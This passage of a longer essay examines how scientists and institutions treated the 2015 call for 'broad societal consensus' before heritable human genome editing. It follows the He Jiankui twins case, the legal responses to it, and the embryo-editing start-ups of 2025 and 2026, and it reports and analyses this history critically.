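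They also did not call their proposal a moratorium. Baylis's lecture slides, *Broad Societal Consensus* (2019), quote an unnamed speaker who explained that the statements after the first two summits had "consciously" avoided the word because people associated it with "very firm rules". But a halt that should last "unless and until" two things happen is in effect a conditional moratorium. It was not binding, and a scientist who ignored it risked only disgrace unless national law also forbade the work.

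### From whether to how

Two of the four hosts, the American academies, had meanwhile set up their own committee, which published *Human Genome Editing* (2017) fourteen months after the summit. The committee recommended that clinical trials of heritable editing "should be permitted only within a robust and effective regulatory framework", and listed ten things the framework must include. Doctors could edit only to prevent a serious disease, and only where there was no reasonable alternative. They could change only genes that researchers had convincingly tied to the disease, and only into versions already common among healthy people. The other requirements covered evidence from earlier experiments, oversight during the trial, follow-up over several generations, transparency, continued reassessment with public input, and safeguards against editing spreading to other uses.

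Societal consensus was not among the ten conditions. Baylis wrote that the committee had "jettisoned" it "with nary a word". The Center for Genetics and Society's *New Human Gene Editing Report is "Unsettling and Disappointing"* quoted the committee as concluding that trials "should be permitted", and Baylis quoted the same words. Both she and the center acknowledged that conditions followed, but the quotation makes the recommendation sound more permissive than it was. The full sentence says "only within", which makes it closer to a prohibition with an exception. The critics were right, however, that the exception did not depend on public agreement.

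The second summit met in Hong Kong in November 2018, days after news of the twins broke. Five of its fourteen organisers, including Baltimore and Doudna, had served in 2015. Baylis, Berg and Lander did not return, and the new members included Alta Charo, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin who had co-chaired the 2017 committee. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers condemned He's work as irresponsible and judged the risks still too great for clinical trials. But they also thought it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials", meaning the scientific and regulatory steps from the laboratory to patients.

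The second summit's organisers wrote that germline editing could become acceptable if researchers dealt with the risks and met further criteria, such as independent oversight and a compelling medical need. One criterion was "attention to societal effects", which a research team could satisfy without anyone's agreement. The organisers expected public acceptability to vary between jurisdictions and lead to different policies. When they summarised the first summit, they recalled that its organisers had called clinical use irresponsible "at that time", but left out both conditions for changing that verdict. The National Academies' *Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2019), a short record of the proceedings by a science writer, mentions the second condition but shortens it to "broad consensus", without the word "societal". That may just be careless summarising, but a reader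 who knew only these two documents would not learn that the first summit had asked for the agreement of society.

Two weeks later *Science* published *Wake-Up Call From Hong Kong* (Dzau, McNutt and Bai, 2018), an editorial by the presidents of the two American academies and the Chinese one. They wanted academies to produce an "expedited report" on the criteria that any reproductive use must meet. They thought academies were well placed to foster "broad scientific consensus on the responsible pursuit" of research and clinical applications, and cited Asilomar as a model. They wanted the agreement to include "society as a whole", but it would be an agreement on standards and criteria. Victor Dzau told Cohen (2018), in *Draw clearer red lines around human gene editing*, that he wanted the technology to move forward and that the next job was to define an "unmet" medical need more precisely.

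| Text | Before clinical use | The public's part |
|---|---|---|
| Summit statement, December 2015 | Resolve safety and efficacy, and reach broad societal consensus | Agree that the use is appropriate |
| US academies' report, February 2017 | Set up a framework with ten elements | Give input as benefits and risks are reassessed |
| Summit statement, November 2018 | Deal with the risks and meet further criteria | Take part in dialogue; acceptability will vary by jurisdiction |
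| *Science* editorial, December 2018 | Agree on specific criteria and standards | Join scientists in that agreement |

In 2015 the question for the public was whether a given use was appropriate at all, and by December 2018 it was which standards the use should meet. Baltimore had opened the first summit by asking, "How, if at all, do we as a society want to use this capability?", but the later texts included no equivalent of "if at all."

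There is a respectable case for the change. Scientists are qualified to set technical standards, and a standard is useful even to a country that never allows the practice, because people may try it elsewhere. The organisers of 2018 could also fairly claim that they had left each country's government to decide whether to proceed. Charo likewise told Cohen that each jurisdiction would decide whether and how to go ahead. But the organisers no longer held that anyone should wait for those decisions before preparing for trials. Preparation favours going ahead, because a finished pathway makes a trial easier to propose, and by then scientists, clinics and prospective parents would have committed a good deal to it.

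Few expert bodies had ever called for consensus. A review of 61 position statements on heritable editing from 2015 to 2018 found only five that encouraged societal consensus, one of them the summit's own, while 48 encouraged public input. Scientists who worked on embryos also tended to see the conditions for clinical use as technical. Jia Chen, who had helped to correct a disease mutation in human embryos in Shanghai, told Cohen that the group would certainly not move to the clinic until it had thoroughly solved the safety problems and the benefits exceeded the risks "by a large margin".

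Even so, after the twins' birth, Baltimore and Feng Zhang, one of the developers of CRISPR, both still quoted the second condition of 2015 to explain what was wrong with He's experiment, as Baylis noted in Issues in Science and Technology. Baltimore then chaired the committee that left the condition out.

### The reasons the 2017 committee gave

Baylis offered several explanations for the committee's "about-face". Most of its members had not signed the 2015 statement, and she thought it possible, even likely, that the committee expected safety problems to be solved eventually but found consensus daunting and preferred to set it aside. She also repeated another writer's suggestion that the likely motives were scientific prestige and a lucrative market.

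The committee gave different reasons. Mutations in single genes cause thousands of inherited diseases. Some couples who carry these mutations cannot have a healthy, genetically related child by testing embryos, or object to discarding the affected ones. For these few families, editing might be the best or only option. The members thought trials needed caution, "but caution does not mean they must be prohibited". Richard Hynes, the other co-chair, said in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report*, "We say proceed with all due caution, but we don't prohibit germline".

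The members wrote that, given the "pluralism of values", it would be surprising if everyone accepted their recommendation, or if those who did shared the same reasons. The report's summary describes how people might accept the ten criteria for different reasons. Supporters could see them as responsible medicine. People who doubted that the benefits outweighed the social concerns might find the criteria strict enough to prevent the harms they feared, and opponents might conclude that no trial would ever meet the criteria. On this account, people can endorse one rule without settling the moral question behind it. But a supporter and an opponent who expect opposite results from the same rule cannot both be right, and whichever of them is wrong will probably withdraw support.

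The committee conceded more to its critics than is usually remembered. It admitted that terms such as "serious disease" were "necessarily vague" and that different societies would interpret them differently. Some people doubted that any regulator could confine editing to disease once it had begun, and the committee answered that, if so, heritable editing would not be permissible. The members also worried about "regulatory havens" that would attract clinics and patients. Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from reviewing any proposal for a trial, and they thought this pushed the technology towards other countries, some without regulation.

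The committee asked for "extensive and inclusive public participation" before trials of uses beyond disease, such as enhancement. It separately recommended that a reassessment of benefits and risks, "with broad ongoing participation and input by the public", should come before anyone considered a trial of heritable editing for disease. Baylis's charge that the committee appeared to want public input only on uses beyond disease is therefore weak. Her more basic complaint still holds, because a public that helps weigh benefits and risks can influence the decision, but the committee did not propose to stop if the public was against it. The committee noted that the FDA, which would make the decision in the United States, had no legal mandate to consider public views on the intrinsic morality of a technology.

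The report contains no evidence for the charge about prestige and money, though a committee would be unlikely to write such motives down. The members' stated reasons are coherent enough to explain their position without those motives. They started from the needs of particular patients, and setting a condition that nobody knew how to meet would have amounted to refusing those patients.

### Baylis's account of consensus

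Baylis admitted in 2017 that she had no complete answer to how we would recognise a broad societal consensus. She suggested starting with communities that already make decisions by consensus, and drew on the philosopher John Beatty, who describes "no-objection" and "let-stand" decisions. A group can treat a matter as decided once nobody objects to it, or once those who disagree are willing to let the decision stand, even if they have not changed their minds. Beatty's example is a Navajo practice of discussing an issue until everyone agrees or the dissenters see no further point in arguing.

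The Quakers, a Christian denomination whose meetings decide without voting, distinguish unity from unanimity. Members need not fully agree with a decision, but they must discern that "as a body they are called in a particular direction". Baylis's last example is the Women's Encampment for a Future of Peace and Justice, which published a handbook in 1983. Its members took consensus to mean that no woman felt that the others had misunderstood her position or failed to give it "a proper hearing". Two of the rules of conduct in the slides from Baylis's 2019 lecture are that people should block a consensus only for principled objections, and that those who do should help to find an alternative.

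Baylis did not choose between these standards, but all of them give people who disagree some say over whether a consensus exists, which a vote or a poll does not. That seems to be what she valued. A parliament can pass a law by a margin of a few votes and ignore the losing side, whereas under any of Baylis's models somebody would have to ask the losing side whether it could live with the result.

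### Two committed objectors

In The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don’t Expect ‘Broad Societal Consensus’*, the geneticist and bioethics researcher Carolyn Riley Chapman considers the case in which one of the people consulted believes that an embryo has the moral status of a person. Anyone who believes this will think it wrong to destroy the embryos that doctors do not implant. Better safety data would not remove that objection, and neither would a longer discussion unless it changed the belief.

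A no-objection rule lets this person stop the technology for as long as he objects. Under a let-stand rule, it could go ahead only if he decided that his objection was no longer worth pressing. People readily give up objections over matters of prudence, and some do so over matters of conscience when they see that they have lost, but that kind of acceptance is hard to tell from exhaustion. Allowing only principled objections to block a decision makes no difference, since his is principled. The Quaker model fits his case worst, because Quakers share a faith and have chosen to belong to the meeting. They can plausibly look for a direction in which they are called together, but a nation of believers and unbelievers has no shared faith to guide that search.

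A disability-rights objector is in a somewhat different position, because part of the objection depends on what other people do. Chapman describes the fear that editing would devalue the lives of disabled people, and that society would become less willing to accommodate them once disability looked like a parent's choice. A government could guarantee services, or restrict editing to diseases that kill in infancy, and an objector who remained uneasy might then let the decision stand. But someone who thinks that removing a disability from future children is itself an insult to the people who have it will not accept services in exchange.

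Both objectors could, in principle, pass the encampment's test. They might be convinced that everyone had understood them and still think the decision badly wrong. Something like this happened in Cambridge in 1977, when George Wald praised the citizens who had just ruled against him. But a fair hearing is compatible with almost any division of opinion. If half the country feels heard and remains opposed, the process has been good, but few people would call the result a consensus on whether the use is appropriate.

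Under Baylis's account, a committed objector therefore has either a veto or a hearing, and letting the decision stand is a middle option only if the objector cooperates. She might answer that this describes people before the process begins, since she argues that people seeking consensus work together differently from people trying to win. That could well be true of many people who are merely worried about designer babies, but it is less likely to be true of these two.

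In a comment below Chapman's essay, Baylis argued that societies have reached such a consensus before, citing the ban on reproductive cloning and the 14-day rule, which limits how long researchers may grow a human embryo in the laboratory. The cloning ban is a valid example, but it forbade something that hardly anybody wanted. The 14-day rule is more relevant because it allows a contested practice. Yet people who regard embryos as persons have never accepted research on a ten-day embryo, and many countries restrict or prohibit embryo research altogether. Where the rule has worked, its opponents have tolerated it as a compromise.

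Baylis also conceded that any consensus on editing would be "fragile", an equilibrium that some event or belief could upset and that people would then have to renegotiate. This is realistic, but it is a problem when consensus is the condition for lifting a halt, because an edited child cannot be unedited if the consensus later collapses.

### Charo's objection and Baylis's reply

Charo thought the standard was unworkable. In a passage that Baylis quotes in Issues in Science and Technology, Charo complained that some critics of the 2018 statement had "weaponized" the language of consensus by calling for an indefinite moratorium until there was a consensus, without describing what one would look like. Charo asked whether they meant a majority and whether it would be measured by polling or voting, and concluded that a global consensus was "simply impossible".

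The Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers of the “Second International Summit”* accused He of violating the 2015 condition and urged the organisers to press governments and the United Nations for enforceable moratoria. The 2015 organisers had written that clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" there was a consensus, so any indefinite halt followed from their own wording. It is a stretch to say that the campaigners weaponised the phrase by taking it literally.

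Charo's objection about the missing description was stronger. But she criticized the version of the clause that is hardest to defend, a *global* consensus, which the 2015 statement does not specify. The scientists who proposed a moratorium in 2019 asked for consensus only within the nation that wished to proceed. That is easier to imagine, although Chapman doubted that even one country could reach it.

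Baylis replied that the many people who accused He Jiankui of defying an international consensus had contradicted the claim that one was unattainable. This argument is weak, because people can appeal to a standard that nobody has ever met, and Baylis had shown in the same article that the accusers meant different things by "consensus". Her other reply is stronger. She suggested that the real objection might be that societal consensus "threatens self-governance by the scientific community", because scientists would have to share their authority over the decision with everyone else.

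Some evidence fits that suspicion. The bioethicist Carolyn Neuhaus, who attended both summits, wrote in The Hastings Center's *Should We Edit the Human Germline* (2018) that such voluntary efforts had largely served to ensure that research could continue. In Hong Kong, she got the impression that some of the organisers were keener on public engagement than on governance. Unlike engagement, governance may change who makes the decision. Nearly every scientist who spoke at the Hong Kong summit disclosed a financial conflict of interest.

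Protecting scientists' independence does not seem to have been Charo's main concern. She accepted that governments, rather than scientists, would decide. Her answer to rogue experiments, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How to Stop Rogue Gene-Editing of Human Embryos*, was a "comprehensive ecosystem" of regulators, patent offices, funders and liability insurers, any of which could obstruct someone like He Jiankui. Her point seems to have been that an institution can act on a law or a licence, but cannot act on a consensus until someone can tell it whether one exists.

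Neuhaus disagreed with both of them. She doubted that consensus was a worthy goal and thought the summits were instead producing compromise, a provisional agreement to follow certain rules in good faith without needing a shared moral view. This is probably the most accurate description of what the academies were doing, though the compromise was among scientists, and most of the objectors who might have had to compromise were not there.

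### Attempts to measure opinion

None of the four texts assigned anyone to find out whether society agreed. People who wanted to know had to infer it from laws, polls and small public events.

Laws were the clearest evidence of consensus. At the second summit, speakers from China, France, India, Japan, Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong described their regulations, and the moderator observed that all seven jurisdictions had prohibited germline modification for reproduction. But a law records what a government decided at the time, often long before CRISPR, and cannot show whether people would object to a particular use today. Expert bodies sometimes just asserted whether a consensus existed. According to *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* (Gyngell, Bowman-Smart and Savulescu, 2019), the Federation of European Academies of Medicine stated in 2017 that there was no broad societal consensus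 in Europe.

Polls suggested that public opinion depended on the purpose of the edit. Gyngell and colleagues, who believe that many uses of heritable editing will be morally required, cite research by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, as a sign that the public may support editing for treatment but not for enhancement. The 2017 committee also found "significant public discomfort", particularly about less serious conditions and cases where parents have alternatives. These findings would help a legislator more than knowing whether people approve of gene editing in general, but they leave the hard cases open. Chapman asks whether a raised risk of cancer in adulthood is serious enough to justify an edit, and points out that the same edit might bring one person into the normal range and enhance another.

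Because Baylis rejects both unanimity and majority rule, no poll percentage could prove that the consensus required in 2015 existed. If 70 per cent were in favour, the minority might have let the matter go or might never accept it, and her account treats those two situations as opposites. An interviewer would have to ask opponents whether they could live with the decision and whether they felt heard.

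Organizers of deliberative events come closer to asking such questions, but the events presented in Hong Kong were small and had other aims. At one workshop, scientists, regulators and members of the public from Britain and China spent two days on genetically modified organisms under a single ground rule, that they would stick to the empirical process and avoid value judgments. The participants liked it very much, but those judgments are what a societal consensus on appropriateness would be about. An international survey on genomics included questions about whether people were familiar with DNA and whether they would donate their data to researchers who work for profit. The answers are useful, but they concern a different subject.

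After a public meeting organised by Japan's National Museum of Emerging Science and Innovation, a third of the participants said they had changed their opinions about human genome engineering. That is a high proportion for one meeting, and it suggests that views on the subject are not fixed. It also means that a poll taken before the meeting would have been a poor guide to opinion after it. The group did reach a consensus that "lots of public discussion" mattered most.

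Neuhaus admired events of this kind because they got people thinking, and warned against giving them any other purpose. If organisers use engagement to win widespread acceptance of germline editing as inevitable, she wrote, it becomes advertising. She thought that good organisers might even encourage dissent. If so, an event held to open up the argument can hardly also be used to certify that the argument is over.

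Several speakers in Hong Kong wanted something larger, such as international treaties or a global observatory for gene editing. Benjamin Hurlbut, one of the critics of Asilomar, told the summit that institutions had to be able to hear religious groups and learn from dissent. Others have since proposed a global citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people from many countries would deliberate. An assembly could at least ask its dissenting members whether they would let a decision stand, but not the billions of people outside it, who might reject its conclusion simply because they were not asked.

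The forum that the academies had offered to establish in 2015 would have been the natural place to start. Three years later, the second summit's organisers called for "an ongoing international forum" as though none existed, and the three presidents repeated the call in their editorial. The academies then set up a commission of experts. The National Academies describe its task as developing a framework for assessing clinical uses "should society conclude" that heritable editing was acceptable; the task did not include finding out whether society had reached that conclusion.

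## He Jiankui and the responses to scientists who defied the consensus

On 25 November 2018, days before the second summit opened, He Jiankui announced on YouTube that a woman had given birth to twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He Jiankui was a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and owned or part-owned several biotechnology companies. At the summit he presented his data and disclosed that a second woman was pregnant. Greely (2019) writes in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* that He Jiankui had expected people to hail him as a hero, or at least a pioneer.

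### The experiment

HIV usually enters immune cells using a surface protein called CCR5. Some people have a natural version of the CCR5 gene that lacks 32 letters of DNA and produces no working protein. According to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, about 10 per cent of people of European origin carry one copy of this version. People with two copies are highly resistant to HIV, although strains that enter through a different protein can still infect them. He Jiankui wanted to give children the same resistance by disabling the gene in embryos.

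*Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) quotes the findings of a later investigation by the Guangdong provincial authorities. From June 2016 He Jiankui assembled a team in secret, and between March 2017 and November 2018 he used forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team had healthy people take the blood tests in the men's place.

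These couples did not need gene editing to have a child without HIV. Washing the father's sperm before fertilisation, which the team also did, effectively prevents transmission. But the couples could not legally get fertility treatment in China, and the experiment gave them access to it. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* puts the payments and care on offer at $40,000. It is therefore hard to know whether the couples wanted gene editing or took part only to have a child.

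The consent form would not have helped the couples decide. It was 23 pages long and highly technical, according to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, and described the project as "AIDS Vaccine Research". It mentioned that the edit could miss its target, but Chen and colleagues found no explanation of how that might affect a child. The team also did not tell the couples that sperm washing was an alternative, or that He Jiankui had a stake in two genetic-testing companies.

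The team transferred edited embryos to two women. One had the twins, and the other had a third child, whose birth a Chinese court later confirmed. Neither twin has the natural 32-letter deletion. Their cells made errors when repairing the cut gene, which left variants that nobody had studied in people. The Associated Press reported that one twin appeared to have both copies altered and the other only one, so the second twin could probably still catch HIV. Chen and colleagues add that the procedure caused unintended changes elsewhere in the girls' DNA. Greely told Stanford Law School that the altered gene might not prevent HIV at all. The editing exposed the children to unknown risks, which their own children could inherit, and offered doubtful protection against a disease that people can avoid in other ways.

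### Which consensus he broke

It was unclear whether Chinese law banned editing embryos for reproduction. Guangdong's investigators stated that it did, but Chen and colleagues found no explicit and legally binding rule at the time. Two Chinese ministries had issued ethical principles in 2003 that plainly ruled out putting a genetically modified embryo into a woman, but these were not binding. The court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence, so a licensed fertility doctor who had done the same thing might have been harder to convict.

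Abroad, most governments that had considered heritable editing had prohibited it, but Greely pointed out that most countries had no law on the subject. He Jiankui therefore ignored a fairly consistent pattern of national bans but broke no worldwide rule.

Scientists agreed much more clearly, at least about safety. The day after the announcement, 122 Chinese scientists condemned the work in an open statement. *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) quotes the statement as calling the work "a major blow" to the image of Chinese life sciences. In *Gene-edited babies* (2019), Wang and Yang, two gene-editing researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, accused He Jiankui of violating the ethical consensus of scientists worldwide and of not understanding genetics well enough. Just weeks before he began the experiment, he had endorsed that consensus in writing, saying it would be "extremely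 irresponsible" to go ahead with germline editing before resolving the safety issues.

He Jiankui reportedly told the summit's organisers that he had followed the criteria in the American academies' 2017 report. The claim can seem plausible on a quick reading, since HIV is a serious disease and he had aimed at a gene variant that many healthy people carry. He also offered ethical principles of his own in a since-retracted paper for The CRISPR Journal.

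But he did not meet several of those criteria. Sperm washing was a reasonable alternative to editing, the twins got new versions of the gene instead of a common one, and he had faked the required oversight. In Issues in Science and Technology, Baylis concluded that he had clearly not met the conditions of either the 2017 report or the Nuffield Council's 2018 report.

The guidance therefore did not permit the experiment, but it may have made it easier for He Jiankui to justify, because a researcher can judge for himself whether his work meets a list of criteria. It would have been much harder for him to claim a societal consensus in favour of an experiment the public had never heard of.

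He also broke the societal condition of 2015, because his secrecy gave nobody outside his circle a chance to agree or object. Researchers at Sun Yat-sen University reported in 2019 that more than 60 per cent of the Chinese public supported therapeutic gene editing in adults and children, while nearly 70 per cent opposed non-medical uses such as raising IQ. But support for treating existing patients does not imply support for editing embryos. Official approval of the births was brief. *People's Daily Online* celebrated them as a "historical breakthrough", then deleted the article as criticism grew.

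Greely thought that the major statements of 2015 to 2018 had in common "the need for public buy-in", by which he meant "at least acceptance if not full approval or consensus". The superintelligence statement also used the phrase "public buy-in" six years later. Greely's definition sets a fairly low standard, and He Jiankui did not try to meet it.

### Colleagues who knew and stayed silent

Several people outside China knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing. Greely names Matthew Porteus and Stephen Quake at Stanford, Mark DeWitt at Berkeley, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, Michael Deem at Rice University, and two ethicists, William Hurlbut and his son Benjamin, the critic of Asilomar. All of them acknowledged discussing embryo editing with him and said they had discouraged it. Several suspected that he was going ahead anyway, and a few knew of a pregnancy months before the announcement.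 None of them told anyone who might have intervened. Chen and colleagues write that some members of this "circle of trust" apparently responded positively to the plan, which casts doubt on the account that everyone had tried to dissuade him.

They had understandable reasons for staying silent. Scientists expect colleagues to keep unpublished ideas private, and a person who breaks that confidence may lose collaborators or face a lawsuit. Porteus said he had thought about telling someone but did not know whom to tell. A professor can report a colleague at the same university to the dean, but no office existed to take a report from a professor in California about a researcher in Shenzhen. David Baltimore called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". *Governing with public engagement* also quotes him as saying "we had no authority to stop him".

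Chen and colleagues accept that speaking up would have required personal sacrifice, but think that those who knew had a duty to do it. Professional codes oblige scientists to report misconduct even when doing so requires some sacrifice. Chen and colleagues also argue that those who stayed silent were partly complicit, because earlier disclosure could have stopped the experiment, given that it closed as soon as the news came out.

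This is probably right about the third child but less certain about the twins, because some confidants learned of the pregnancy only after it had begun. Those who only suspected a plan would have had to persuade a Chinese university or ministry to investigate a man who belonged to the government's top talent programme and had forged his paperwork. An inquiry at that stage might have failed. But a public warning would not have needed officials to cooperate, and He Jiankui could hardly have continued in secret afterwards.

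The universities' inquiries led to little public accountability. Stanford cleared Porteus, Quake and William Hurlbut in April 2019 after finding that they had not taken part in the research. Rice opened an investigation of Deem, who had told the Associated Press that he was in China when participants gave their consent. Deem later left Rice, which does not appear to have published its findings.

Peter Mills, in Issues in Science and Technology, offers a broader explanation of why self-regulation failed. In 1975, he argues, it was just about possible to gather everyone who could use recombinant DNA at one conference centre. CRISPR was so much easier to use that the first person to attempt a pregnancy with it was likely to be someone on the fringes of science, with little attachment to the norms of its elite. This fairly describes how the tool spread, but He Jiankui was not really out of the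 elite's reach. He had been corresponding with some of its members for months, and they knew enough to be worried.

### Punishment and new rules

He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019 and he lost his funding. On 30 December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. *Human genome editing: how to prevent rogue actors* reports that he and two embryologists, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, all pleaded guilty. Zhang got two years in prison and Qin got a suspended sentence of 18 months. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* gives their fines as one million and half a million yuan respectively.

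Greely also wanted scientists themselves to punish He Jiankui. Greely recommended that colleagues shun him, journals refuse his papers and funders blacklist him, so that ambitious researchers would see such an experiment as "a suicidal career move". The model was the case of Martin Cline, whose career never recovered from the unapproved gene therapy of 1980. Greely conceded that collective ostracism could turn into McCarthyism, and wanted each scientist to decide individually whether to take part.

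China changed its rules quickly. In early 2019 the National Health Commission drafted regulations that would send high-risk techniques, including germline editing, to national review. That May, leading Chinese ethicists called in *Nature* for regulation, registration, monitoring and better education, as *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts. In July the government approved a national committee on the ethics of science. The most important change was an amendment to the criminal law, which took effect in March 2021 and made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the gravest cases. Prosecutors no longer need to show that the defendant lacked a medical licence. In 2024 China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines that rule out clinical germline editing for now.

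In 2021, Chen and colleagues doubted that new rules would change the conditions that had produced the experiment. He Jiankui had worked in a system that rewarded "world firsts", pressed universities to turn research into products, and treated ethics committees as a foreign formality. A later case suggests that oversight of gene editing remains uneven. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) reports that a child died in China in 2025 after experimental treatment for a condition that did not threaten her life. The treatment did not involve heritable changes, so the criminal offence created in 2021 did not cover it.

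The World Health Organization set up an expert committee within weeks of the births. In July 2019 its director-general asked regulators everywhere not to allow further clinical work on heritable editing until people had properly considered the implications. A registry for human genome editing research followed that August, and in 2021 the committee published a governance framework that included a way to report suspicious work. None of this binds a government or a researcher. A registry is also a weak defence against concealment, since He Jiankui registered his trial with the Chinese registry on 8 November 2018, long after he had transferred the twins' embryos.

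### Rebrikov and He Jiankui's return

Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, was the first scientist to challenge the norm openly after the scandal. In June 2019 he told *Nature* that he was considering transferring embryos with an edited CCR5 gene to women with HIV. He then turned to couples in which both partners were deaf because of faults in the GJB2 gene. Every child of such a couple would inherit the condition, so testing embryos could not help them. This gave him a better medical case than He Jiankui had, though many deaf people would deny that deafness is a disease that needs preventing.

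Rebrikov said he would seek official approval before transferring any embryo. The Russian health ministry called clinical use premature in October 2019 and endorsed the World Health Organization's position. Nobody has since reported a pregnancy from his work. He experimented on eggs and embryos in the laboratory, which the 2015 statement had allowed.

He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and soon announced research on gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. In 2023 he proposed testing an edit against Alzheimer's disease in mice and in human embryos that could not develop, but he did not propose a pregnancy. A private university in Wuhan hired him that year, less than five years after the births, so the shunning that Greely had recommended was far from complete.

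### Companies that want to edit embryos

The newest challenge to the consensus comes from American investors. In Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who spent six years on embryo editing in Oregon, said he had seen no sign of anyone pushing towards clinical use until several companies appeared in 2025.

| Company | Aim | Position by October 2026 |
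|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Prevent inherited disease | Active, with nearly $30 million |
| Manhattan Genomics | Prevent inherited disease | Closed after a dispute between its founders |
| Bootstrap Bio | Prevent disease and enhance traits such as intelligence | Closed for lack of money |
| Origin Genomics | Edit genes "at the earliest stages of life" | Active, founded in March 2026 |
| Nucleus Genomics | Add editing to its embryo-screening business | Funding research at Columbia University |

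These positions come mainly from a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site ifeng.com summarised that October. Preventive's investors include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Cathy Tie, He Jiankui's former partner, co-founded Manhattan Genomics and then started Origin. According to Undark, she said Manhattan closed in March 2026, but the Financial Times put the closure some months earlier. Neither of the closed companies had announced a scientific breakthrough.

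Gene editing has improved since 2018. Newer tools such as base editing change single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, which avoids many of the errors in the twins' genes. *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* (Brown, 2026) describes a June 2026 Columbia study that used base editing on human embryos without causing abnormal chromosomes or large deletions. One of the study's co-authors works for Nucleus. Scientific American reports that the researchers called a move to the clinic "premature". Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer who was not involved, thought the work did not establish safety across the whole genome. The embryos had no disease-causing mutation to repair, and mosaicism remains a problem.

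The congressional bar on FDA review still blocks a legal attempt in the United States. Congress has attached this rider of roughly 100 words to its annual spending bills for about a decade. Benjamin Hurlbut told Undark that it had "held a line" and bought time for discussion. Manhattan Genomics had campaigned to revise it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering experiments abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. One biologist told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos overseas within 12 to 24 months.

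A reporter told KQED that Preventive's executives had privately spoken of an interested couple with a genetic disease. Lucas Harrington, the company's founder, called this inaccurate and said that Preventive would not bring a baby to term until preclinical research had shown the technology to be safe. Origin has promised to operate only in the United States and to follow US rules.

### Did the norm fail?

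One could argue that the norm failed in 2018. Scientists had agreed on a halt, one of them ignored it, his peers did not stop him, and seven years later investors put tens of millions of dollars into companies with the same general aim. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, thinks many of the founders really want to make "improved" babies, and he told the Financial Times that they could not be stopped.

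On the other reading, the response to the breach made the norm stronger. A norm depends partly on what happens to people who break it, and before 2018 nobody knew what that would be. He Jiankui went to prison, China wrote a specific crime into its law, and Rebrikov asked for permission and did not go ahead when the ministry objected. No birth from an edited embryo has come to light since the third child's. The stigma also seems to make it harder for companies to raise money. Will Harborne, a partner at an investment firm, said that ethical concerns made the firm unwilling to back embryo editing for now, and Chase Denecke, Bootstrap's founder, found it harder to raise funds in this field than in most. The Broad Institute, which licenses the newer editing tools, forbids licensees to use them on the human germline.

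The absence of reported births is weaker evidence than it seems, because a researcher who feared prison would have good reason to hide one. The world learned about the twins largely because He Jiankui wanted credit. Low demand could also explain much of the restraint. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to couples who would be almost certain to pass a disorder to every embryo. Competent researchers may also have held back because the tools weren't good enough.

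Rebrikov's case is better evidence of restraint, because he had the skill, a plan and possible patients, and still waited for the authorities. But he might have stopped because he feared Russian regulators, rather than because he respected the views of scientists or society. The clearest test would be a company with a reliable technique and a country willing to host it. Waiting until the public had agreed would show that the norm restrained the company, while going ahead as soon as its own scientists were satisfied would show that only technical difficulty and national law had been holding it back.

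The companies' own statements already suggest which is more likely. Preventive has promised to wait for evidence of safety, but not for society's agreement. When Armstrong announced that he was looking for an embryo-editing company to back, he displayed Pew Research Center polling that showed support for editing to treat serious disease. Undark notes that in the 20-country survey behind such claims, majorities in 16 countries also considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, a result that an investor could leave out to show public approval.

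Respectable institutions have also become more willing to debate people who want to edit embryos. In April 2026 The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, hosted an online debate between Tie and the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen. The Center for Genetics and Society objected that this lent her credibility, and quoted her boast that an early-stage start-up does not usually get to do such things. Debating someone who has harmed nobody is easier to defend than embracing someone who has, and reaching societal consensus would require such debates. But the event suggests that He Jiankui is stigmatized more for his recklessness than for his goal.

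The condemnation therefore seems to have strengthened only half of the 2015 norm. Scientists, regulators and most of the companies now agree that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before the technique is safe, and a person who does so risks prison in China and a ruined reputation elsewhere. The other half, that society should first agree the use is appropriate, has much less support. The organisers of the third summit, in London in 2023, did say that "societal discussion and policy debate" had not concluded. But He Jiankui's experiment was so dangerous and so badly conducted that people could condemn it without relying on the need for society's agreement. A careful company with good data and willing parents would be a harder test of that condition.

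## The 2019 call for a global moratorium with national opt-outs

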